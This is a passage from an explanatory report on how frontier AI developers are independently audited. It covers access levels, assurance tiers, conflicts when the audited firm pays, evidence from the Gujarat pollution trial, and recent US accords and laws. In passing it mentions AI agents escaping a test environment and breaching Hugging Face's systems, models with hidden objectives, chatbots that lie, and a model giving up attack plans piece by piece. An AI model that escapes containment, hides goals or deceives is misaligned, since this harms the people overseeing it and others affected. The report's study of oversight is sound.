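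These are Charnock and colleagues' definitions, and other writers use the same words differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents, defines grey-box access as having the logs, the instructions given to the model and records of what an agent did, but none of the model's internals. A hospital that runs another company's model could have grey-box access under that definition but only black-box access under Charnock and colleagues'. Anyone who reads "grey-box" in an audit report should check what the auditor received.

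White-box access is most valuable when a model's answers may be misleading. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only API access did not. This suggests that white-box access helps, but because the successful team also had the training data, the result doesn't show how much the weights alone would have helped.

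Goyal and colleagues also ran their own experiments. They varied how much of a model's internals an auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and the size of the auditor's "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out the audit. They tried this on three tasks:

| Task | Models audited | What helped the auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe, more than access to internals |
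| Detect whether the developer swapped in the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internals, especially the model's early layers |
| Detect lies in a chatbot's answers | Four language models | A first layer of internal access; more queries and a larger probe helped modestly |

When the probe met kinds of lie that it hadn't seen in training, more access didn't always help, though a larger probe did.

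Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and developers can sometimes trade one resource for another. For example, a developer that won't give access to its model's internals could offer a bias auditor more queries instead. This is useful in negotiations, but it probably wouldn't help an auditor looking for a hidden goal. The researchers trained their probes on examples with known answers, which an auditor who doesn't know what the hidden goal is wouldn't have. The classifiers they studied were also tiny compared with a frontier model.

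An assessor needs information and time as well as access to the model. Charnock and colleagues define access to include the developer's own test results, details of its safeguards and facts about its training data. Goyal and colleagues describe how little information, time and model access investigators may get, even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems, the only outside investigation lasted six days and covered seven questions agreed beforehand, and the investigators could not query the main model involved.

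The EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They would use the lowest for a minor update and consider the highest when a model is a step change from earlier ones or when the decision to release it depends on the evaluation.

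Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving assessors access. Someone who collects enough of a model's word probabilities can work out parts of its design, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can mostly manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. They also suggest special interfaces that allow some white-box tests without sharing the weights. Tools that would hide the developer's model from the assessor and the assessor's questions from the developer are less mature. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried one, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

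If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can.

### Four ways to be right about a part and wrong about the whole

An assessor can verify a claim correctly and still leave the bank with the wrong idea. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error," in which somebody treats an assessment of one part of a company as enough to judge the whole. They describe four kinds.

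Portfolio blindness means examining a developer's best-known system and overlooking a riskier one. The public chatbot might pass every test while the developer's engineers use an internal coding agent that has no filters and can change the company's servers.

Configuration drift means that the system in use no longer matches the one that was audited. Suppose an assessor tests a model that can only write text, and a month later the developer lets it send emails and run code. The weights are identical, but the model can now do much more damage. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and to withdraw the findings automatically when those conditions change. They would have auditors review things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, examine new releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to watch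 for changes in settings.

Safe parts can also add up to an unsafe system, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. A model might refuse to plan an attack on a hospital's network but answer ten separate questions that each look innocent. A program that sends it those questions one at a time and combines the answers would have most of the plan. Conversely, strong controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe.

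The last kind, boundary mismatch, is about security. A developer might protect its API with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the assessor tested. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This makes sense for a frontier developer, whose most dangerous model may be one it doesn't sell. But there is no standard way to combine the findings into one judgement about a company, and Brundage and colleagues say this still needs research. A bank buying an AI product might reasonably prefer a firm assessment of that product to a vague assessment of its developer.

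### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to show how much an auditor has checked and how much the auditor has taken on trust. A higher level doesn't mean that the developer is safer, because an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
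|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Usually a few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; interviews across the company | White-box access to all models; all relevant staff, records and decisions | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections |
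| What it detects | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| What it misses | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Completely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
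| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Achievable already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, if significant investment began soon | Possibly late 2027, if significant investment began soon |

At AAL-1, the auditor still relies heavily on what the developer says. The auditor can read the documents and run tests, but can't say much about whether staff follow the documents. Brundage and colleagues accept that some other professions wouldn't call this work an audit.

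An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor reruns some of the developer's tests, checks that the model on sale is the one under audit, and interviews people in several departments. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is trying to deceive the audit team.

At AAL-3, the auditor can examine anything, and compute accounting should reveal any large training run the developer failed to mention. But even the best alignment techniques may have unknown weaknesses, so the auditor still can't promise that a model will behave well in new conditions.

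AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where inspectors have to assume the other side may cheat. Several independent teams would check each other's work, and some would take chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need audits like this to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates. They give a single figure for AAL-3 and AAL-4, which is hard to believe given how much more work AAL-4 involves. The lower levels look affordable for this industry. If each of the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025 bought one AAL-2 audit a year at $1 million, together they would spend $12 million a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

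### Have the readiness dates held up?

The dates in the table were estimates. The date for AAL-2 was the first that could be checked, and AAL-2 seems to be running late. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would require investment in standard methods and in ways to protect developers' secrets. In September 2026, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. That same month, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, described outside evaluations to date as mostly pre-release tests through external interfaces.

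Parts of AAL-2 have since appeared in practice. The heads of several frontier developers have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and METR's assessment at Anthropic drew on interviews and internal data, as an AAL-2 audit would. That assessment examined the pace of the company's progress, however, not its safety practices. GovAI wants such assessments to be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter. They would cover how developers monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do and whether the models are aligned.

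AAL-3 now looks unlikely to be achieved in early 2027. It would require white-box access to every model and reliable compute accounting, and most developers have barely begun to let evaluators work inside the company.

Demand for auditors may be growing faster than the methods they need. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, so the auditors may have to start before those standards are ready.

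## Do independent checks work when the checked company pays?

The AI companies that have agreed to hire external safety auditors will presumably use the auditee-pays model, because most audits do. Under this model, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same auditor again.

Suppose a developer asks three firms to quote for an audit of its safeguards against hacking, and one of them criticised its last client in public. The developer can hire one of the other two without bribing anybody or even saying what result it wants. Auditors know this, so a reputation for leniency is worth money to them. An auditor who has already decided to approve the safeguards can also skip most of the testing and offer a lower price.

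### A randomised trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether this incentive corrupts audits comes from polluting factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has made plants with high pollution potential hire an auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

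Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the regulator, the plants and the auditors all considered the audit results unreliable. A plant typically paid about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around $800, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

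The researchers worked with the regulator to change the auditors' terms. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. At random, 233 plants got the new terms for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new terms made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
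2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these "backchecks".
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter got $800 and the least accurate quarter got $700.

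To find out how honest the ordinary audits were, the researchers also sent the colleges to take readings at a sample of plants still audited under the old terms. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors put 73% of their figures between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' figures. An auditor who invents a figure has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously clean.

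Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old terms falsely showed compliance. The new terms cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting remained, and auditors on the new terms still reported too many smoke readings just below the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants with the new terms. Better auditors volunteering for the new terms therefore can't explain the improvement. The auditors changed their behaviour when their terms changed, although some psychologists had argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The new fee was about $420 higher than the old one, which was less than the extra $520 or so that the researchers estimated it cost to do the work properly.

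About six months after the last audits, plants audited under the new terms polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others, a modest reduction compared with the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten.

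The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. Higher fees alone wouldn't stop a plant from paying extra for a good report. Back-checks alone would be weak if plants could still choose the most lenient auditor, and random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. The researchers have some non-randomised evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

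### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Their basic finding, that the same audit firm reports more honestly when its client can't choose or pay it, seems likely to hold for AI auditors too, but it is harder to stop AI companies from choosing and paying their auditors.

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because they measured something definite. The legal limit for particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the colleges used the same technology and procedures as the auditors. If an auditor reported 140 and a college found 300 ten days later, there was good reason to question the auditor's reading.

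Some AI audits could have back-checks of this kind. A second assessor could rerun the same hacking exercises on the same version of a model, or compare the dates on test logs. But many of the most important findings are judgements, with no agreed way to measure them. One example is METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. If a second assessor had reached a much lower figure, that wouldn't have shown that METR was lenient or careless.

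The small number of frontier developers is another problem. If a dozen developers each had one audit a year, and an overseer repeated 20% of them, there would be two or three back-checks a year, far too few to rank several auditors by accuracy. The overseer would do better to repeat a small part of every audit.

Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all certified to measure the same pollutants. In AI safety, a specialist in biological risk can't easily replace a specialist in deceptive models.

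An AI developer can also withhold access. METR charged Anthropic nothing for its long assessment but still needed the company's permission for access. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors who want access to future models may feel pressure to avoid findings that would upset the developer. A central pool of fees would leave this pressure in place unless developers also had to admit whichever auditor they were assigned.

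The plants cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. An honest report on an AI developer will have less effect if nobody who reads it can penalise the developer or refuse to buy from it.

### Factory audits and credit ratings

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. *The New York Times* reported that month that the factory had recently passed an inspection for SA8000, an international labour standard that covers health and safety. RINA, an Italian certifier, had issued the certificate about three weeks before the fire, relying on inspectors from a local firm. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson. But barred windows and locked exits had trapped many of the workers, and these are the sort of thing a safety inspection is supposed to catch. (Whether victims can sue a certifier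 is a separate question.)

One disaster can't show that payment was to blame. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) provides better evidence from nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when an individual auditor had visited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training. Who paid wasn't decided at random, so factories that paid for their own audits may have been better run, but the result is consistent with the one from Gujarat.

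Credit rating agencies have a similar problem, because the companies selling debt usually pay the agencies to rate it. The US government's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. This figure doesn't measure the effect of payment, since an honest agency could also have failed to foresee the collapse in house prices.

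Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues are more informative. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single rating agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the more business-minded team that produced them. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. Incompetence would be a hard way to explain this, because an incompetent agency has no obvious reason to make bigger mistakes about its more valuable clients.

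### New York's hiring tools

New York City was early to require audits of AI. Its Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit.

The audit is mostly arithmetic. If a tool passes 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

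Few employers have published any audit results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the tools. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and the employer first decides whether its tool does so. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer has ignored the law, uses no such tool or has decided that the law doesn't apply.

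In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforced the law. The city's consumer agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The agency had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, but a rejected candidate may never know that software was involved.

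The law's main failure therefore arose before the auditors' honesty became relevant. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, says the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. It also warns that badly designed outside assessment could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. Better payment rules wouldn't solve any of these problems, because an independent auditor can still examine the wrong question.

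### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act has stronger rules for a smaller group of companies. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous twelve months and must promise not to sell it any in the following twelve. The fee must not depend on the result, and no auditor can do the job for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and the company must publish the report and its response to any recommendations.

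The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. Some contained negative findings, so auditors will sometimes criticise a company that pays them, at least when the law requires the audit and the public can read it. The European Commission also investigates platforms itself, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included misleading users with its blue ticks. The Commission may therefore contradict an auditor who approves a platform's conduct.

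That is a weak back-check, because the Commission investigates only some platforms and doesn't aim to grade their auditors. The platform also still chooses the auditor, which can hope for repeat business for as long as ten years.

### The allegations about Delve

In March 2026, someone alleged fraud in the market for SOC 2 reports on companies' information systems. Delve, a startup that investors had valued at $300 million, sells software that uses AI to automate this compliance work.

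*Delve* (2026), published under the pseudonym DeepDelver, accuses the AI start-up Delve of producing fake evidence and of writing auditors' conclusions that audit firms then approved without proper checks. DeepDelver is a former client, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The accusations rest partly on a leaked spreadsheet that DeepDelver says contains hundreds of draft reports.

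The founders deny the allegations. They say the posts rely on fabricated claims and on screenshots and data taken out of context, and they blame "a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". Delve says it isn't an auditor and has "never signed an audit report", according to a press report reposted by Infinity Compliance. DeepDelver claimed that Delve steered most customers towards a few audit firms. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports Delve's reply that customers can choose their own auditors and that the firms in its network are widely used.

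Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. This shows that the relationship ended, but it doesn't prove the accusations. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on them.

The concern about quick SOC 2 audits doesn't depend on whether Delve is guilty. In May 2026, the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, issued an alert about firms that use outside software to do many of these audits. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which doesn't mention Delve, describes the risk of different clients getting identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. An AICPA vice president said some firms were relying too heavily on the software and not applying the professional judgement the standards require.

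American accounting firms check each other's work through peer review. The AICPA told reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 audit is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as an unreasonably short timetable, they may pick about five audits led by different partners and compare the reports. This is sensible because a copied report can look fine when read alone.

However, Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new firm can sell its reports for some time before anyone peer-reviews its work. The article also quotes an AICPA notice about an unnamed compliance vendor, in which the institute promised to act against any members found to have broken professional standards.

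The customers have mixed motives too. A startup often buys a SOC 2 report because a bigger company won't sign a contract without one. If the bigger company files the report without examining it, the startup has no reason to pay for a strict auditor. Jeff Brown, an adviser at IANS, argues that the market has put speed ahead of whether the controls work. Frontier AI certificates could have the same problem if buyers check only whether a developer has one.

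### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues fear that AI auditors who compete for developers' contracts will become rubber stamps. They list several other possible payers but recommend none yet, because there is little evidence about which would work. The Gujarat trial is a rare piece of such evidence. Each option in the table would weaken the developer's hold over its auditor but create a different difficulty.

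| Who would pay? | What might improve? | What could still go wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| A pool run by a regulator | The developer can't withhold the fee or shop around | The regulator needs to know which auditors are competent |
| An industry-wide levy | The same, and it could start without a new law | Developers may control the body that collects and spends the money |
| Businesses that use AI in risky or regulated work | The payer wants to know whether the product is safe | Each business may wait for another to pay, and may care less about harm to strangers |
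| Insurers | They lose money if the auditor overlooks a risk | They care mainly about harms they would have to pay for |
| Donors | The auditor needs no fee from the developer | The donors may have ties to developers themselves |

Brundage and colleagues are most interested in regulators and insurers. They think insurers would be natural clients for auditors because insurers need accurate risk estimates. Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents. The paper discloses this and says that most of its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it, but the affiliation is still worth bearing in mind.

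Changing who pays the auditor would achieve little if the developer still chose the firm. Even if a levy covered the bill, a reputation for leniency would be as valuable to auditors as before. Assigning the auditor but leaving the developer to pay could also fail, because the auditor might have to negotiate its fee with a developer that wanted a cheap, shallow audit. This is why Duflo and colleagues combined random assignment with a fixed fee.

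### Rotation, disclosure and an overseer

Rotation means making a company change its auditor every few years. Its supporters hope that a new auditor will notice what the old one had stopped seeing, and the study of factory audits offers some evidence for this. But Gujarat already barred plants from keeping the same auditor for more than three years when 29% of readings were false. A plant that has to replace one lenient auditor can look for another. In frontier AI, rotation would also lose the old auditor's knowledge of a developer's systems, which a new team might need weeks to rebuild.

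Disclosing financial ties is a cheaper reform. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. They also want standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop for an auditor who will accept weaker ones. Disclosure would help a bank decide how far to trust a report, but it does little to change the auditor's incentive. Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even though everybody knew that the plants paid them.

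A body that oversees auditors could do more. After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can fine them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for frontier AI. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation.

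The PCAOB's record is somewhat encouraging. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the board's 2025 inspections found significantly fewer cases of auditors giving opinions without enough evidence than its 2024 inspections did. One year of improvement doesn't show that oversight caused it. More than twenty years after Congress created the board, its inspectors still find such cases, even though auditing has far more settled rules than AI.

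Legislators have been more willing to supervise auditors than to change how clients hire them. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory auditor rotation after Enron, but it didn't become law. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, which gave companies less power to withhold payment over a rating they disliked, but companies still chose the agency. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

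### Can reputation keep auditors honest?

Defenders of the auditee-pays model reply that auditors depend on their reputations. If an auditor's reports turn out to be worthless, nobody will buy them, so an auditor that expects to stay in business should resist pressure from any one client.

The strength of this argument depends on how many clients the auditor has and how likely a false report is to be exposed. Suppose an auditor has twelve clients, and each brings in $100,000 of profit a year and would normally stay for five years. If a harsh report has a 50% chance of driving that client away, honesty costs the auditor 0.5 × $500,000 = $250,000 on average. If a false report is exposed and all twelve clients leave, the auditor loses $6 million. Honesty is therefore more profitable if the chance of exposure is above about 4%.

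An auditor with a single client would lose only $500,000 if a false report came to light, so the chance of exposure would have to be above 50% to deter it. A back-check rate of 20%, as in Gujarat, would be enough to deter an auditor with more to lose, but not this one. This is a problem for frontier AI, where a specialist auditor may have only two or three clients.

The calculation also treats an audit firm as a single decision-maker. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had about 85,000 employees and nearly ninety years of reputation to lose, and it collapsed in 2002. But the partners who handled Enron's account benefited directly from keeping the client, while the whole firm shared the damage from the scandal.

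A developer can nevertheless keep working with an assessor that has criticized it. METR has published its disagreements with Anthropic, and Anthropic still gave it more access in October 2026. Defenders can fairly cite this as a case in which an assessor and a developer both valued credibility, though METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees.

The harder question for defenders of company-paid checks is whether strictness or leniency wins an auditor more business. Gujarat's auditors also had repeat customers and a certificate to lose, but they won business by being cheap and lenient, because the plants hired them and the regulator had largely stopped using the reports. A reputation for strictness becomes valuable when the people who rely on audit reports refuse those from lenient auditors. A large bank could do this today by publishing a list of the AI auditors whose reports it will accept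 and hiring someone to repeat a few of their tests each year.

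## How are private checks being built into law and public commitments?

A bank that refuses reports from lenient auditors protects itself, but other buyers may not do the same. A government can go further by deciding who may audit AI developers and requiring developers to hire those auditors. Officials and legislators are trying several versions of this. The mildest is a promise with no penalty for breaking it. The strictest would require a licensed assessor to report an urgent danger to a cabinet secretary within three days.

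### Regulatory markets

Much of the thinking comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist. In 2019 Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. In ordinary regulation, a government agency writes detailed rules and sends inspectors. In a regulatory market, the government decides only what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators, which work out their own rules and methods for achieving it. Companies must sign up with a private regulator and pay it, but they can choose which one. If a private regulator's clients miss the outcome, the government can take away its licence.

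Suppose a government decides that self-driving cars may cause at most one death per 200 million miles. One private regulator might make carmakers run a million simulated journeys before each software update. Another might monitor near misses on the road and restrict any model of car that has too many. The government counts the deaths, so it doesn't need to know in advance which method is better. If the second regulator's cars cause one death per 100 million miles, that regulator has missed the target and could face penalties.

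A private regulator has more power than an auditor because it writes the criteria as well as checking compliance with them. Supporters argue that governments are too slow, and know too little about AI, to write good technical rules. They also argue that competition would give private regulators a reason to invent better and cheaper methods.

This works for cars because fatal accidents are common enough to count, but it works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose the government will tolerate one catastrophe in a thousand years, and a careless private regulator allows its clients to cause one every hundred years on average. That regulator still has about an 82% chance of seeing no catastrophe in its first 20 years. During that time, developers could choose it because it is lenient, as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. To prevent this, the government would have to judge the private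 regulators' methods, which would take much of the expertise it was hoping to do without.

### The White House accord

The most prominent voluntary scheme, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has no licences and no required outcome. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

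Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four "layers" that each company committed to:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and after release. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
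3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies had a recent reason to mention hacking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

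The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories accepted that turning the commitments into law might make sense over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

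The main problem is the phrase "operating as intended", under which an auditor checks whether a company follows its controls but not whether those controls are adequate. Suppose a company's control is to have staff review one in every 10,000 sessions in which an AI agent uses the internet. An auditor could confirm that staff review that many, and the company would have kept its third commitment. The company's own staff and board would decide whether one in 10,000 is enough.

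Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, notes that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A firm could also help design a company's controls and then audit them, which ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers to do. Desai wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work. Desai's firm would probably gain business from such rules, but anyone can confirm that the definitions are missing by reading the four commitments.

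The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House announced some on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and should announce a process for putting its internal controls in place by the same day. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

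These deadlines are for starting work. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The auditor's job has also become less clear. In the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work, mostly by reading records, interviewing staff and trying out the controls. The December statement describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like testing each new model as it appears, a job that needs different people.

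The dates are still somewhat useful because, in January, a journalist or customer can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is and what the auditor has agreed to examine. A company without an answer will have broken a public promise. But the four commitments don't include publishing the auditor's report, so outsiders may learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

### An industry standards body

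AI companies need shared standards if they are to police each other. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a US-led body to test frontier models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the essay prompted talks between Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The talks began before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

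OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it, Anthropic and Google were working to create an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By the end of the month, the body was reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

FINRA is a hard model to copy. It is a private body that writes rules for brokers, inspects them, fines them and can expel them. It can enforce its rules because American law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to it, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't keep dealing with the public.

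An AI developer could decline to join a voluntary body, or go on selling its models after being expelled from one. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised Trump against the idea. If Meta stayed out, the members would bear the cost and delay of testing while a large competitor did not, which would give them a reason to keep the tests easy.

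Elon Musk has suggested that rival developers, including three or four Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. This would help with the shortage of assessors, because AI companies already employ many of the people who can do the work. But a company that tests a competitor's model has an interest in delaying its release. Companies that test each other repeatedly might also become lenient with one another. Few developers would want to give a rival the deep access that the hardest tests require.

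Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change how companies behave. Bogen wants measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix what the testers find, and a clear division of responsibilities. An industry body could write the standards, but making an unwilling company fix its model is harder without a law.

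### What the states have tried

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law for frontier developers, in September 2025. Most of its duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, but the law doesn't require them to hire an auditor. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

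California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess its risks. An earlier draft would also have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The state can punish a developer for ignoring its framework, but it has no auditor inside the company to detect this. It relies mainly on the company's disclosures and on whistleblowers, whom the law protects.

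Illinois's SB 315 addresses this gap with annual audits. Virginia's HB 797 is more cautious and provides for a study, while Connecticut has opted for a pilot. A study is a reasonable choice for a state that doubts whether enough competent assessors exist.

Two other California bills deal with the assessors. SB 813, introduced in 2025, came closest to Hadfield's idea. Its original version would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Published accounts disagree on whether SB 813 later failed or passed in an amended form, so its status needs to be confirmed in the legislature's own record.

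AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of auditor misconduct. Enrolling is much easier than earning a licence, and a register wouldn't show that an auditor is any good. It would still help customers find out who an auditor is and whether the state knows of complaints.

### The FRONTIER Act's two checks

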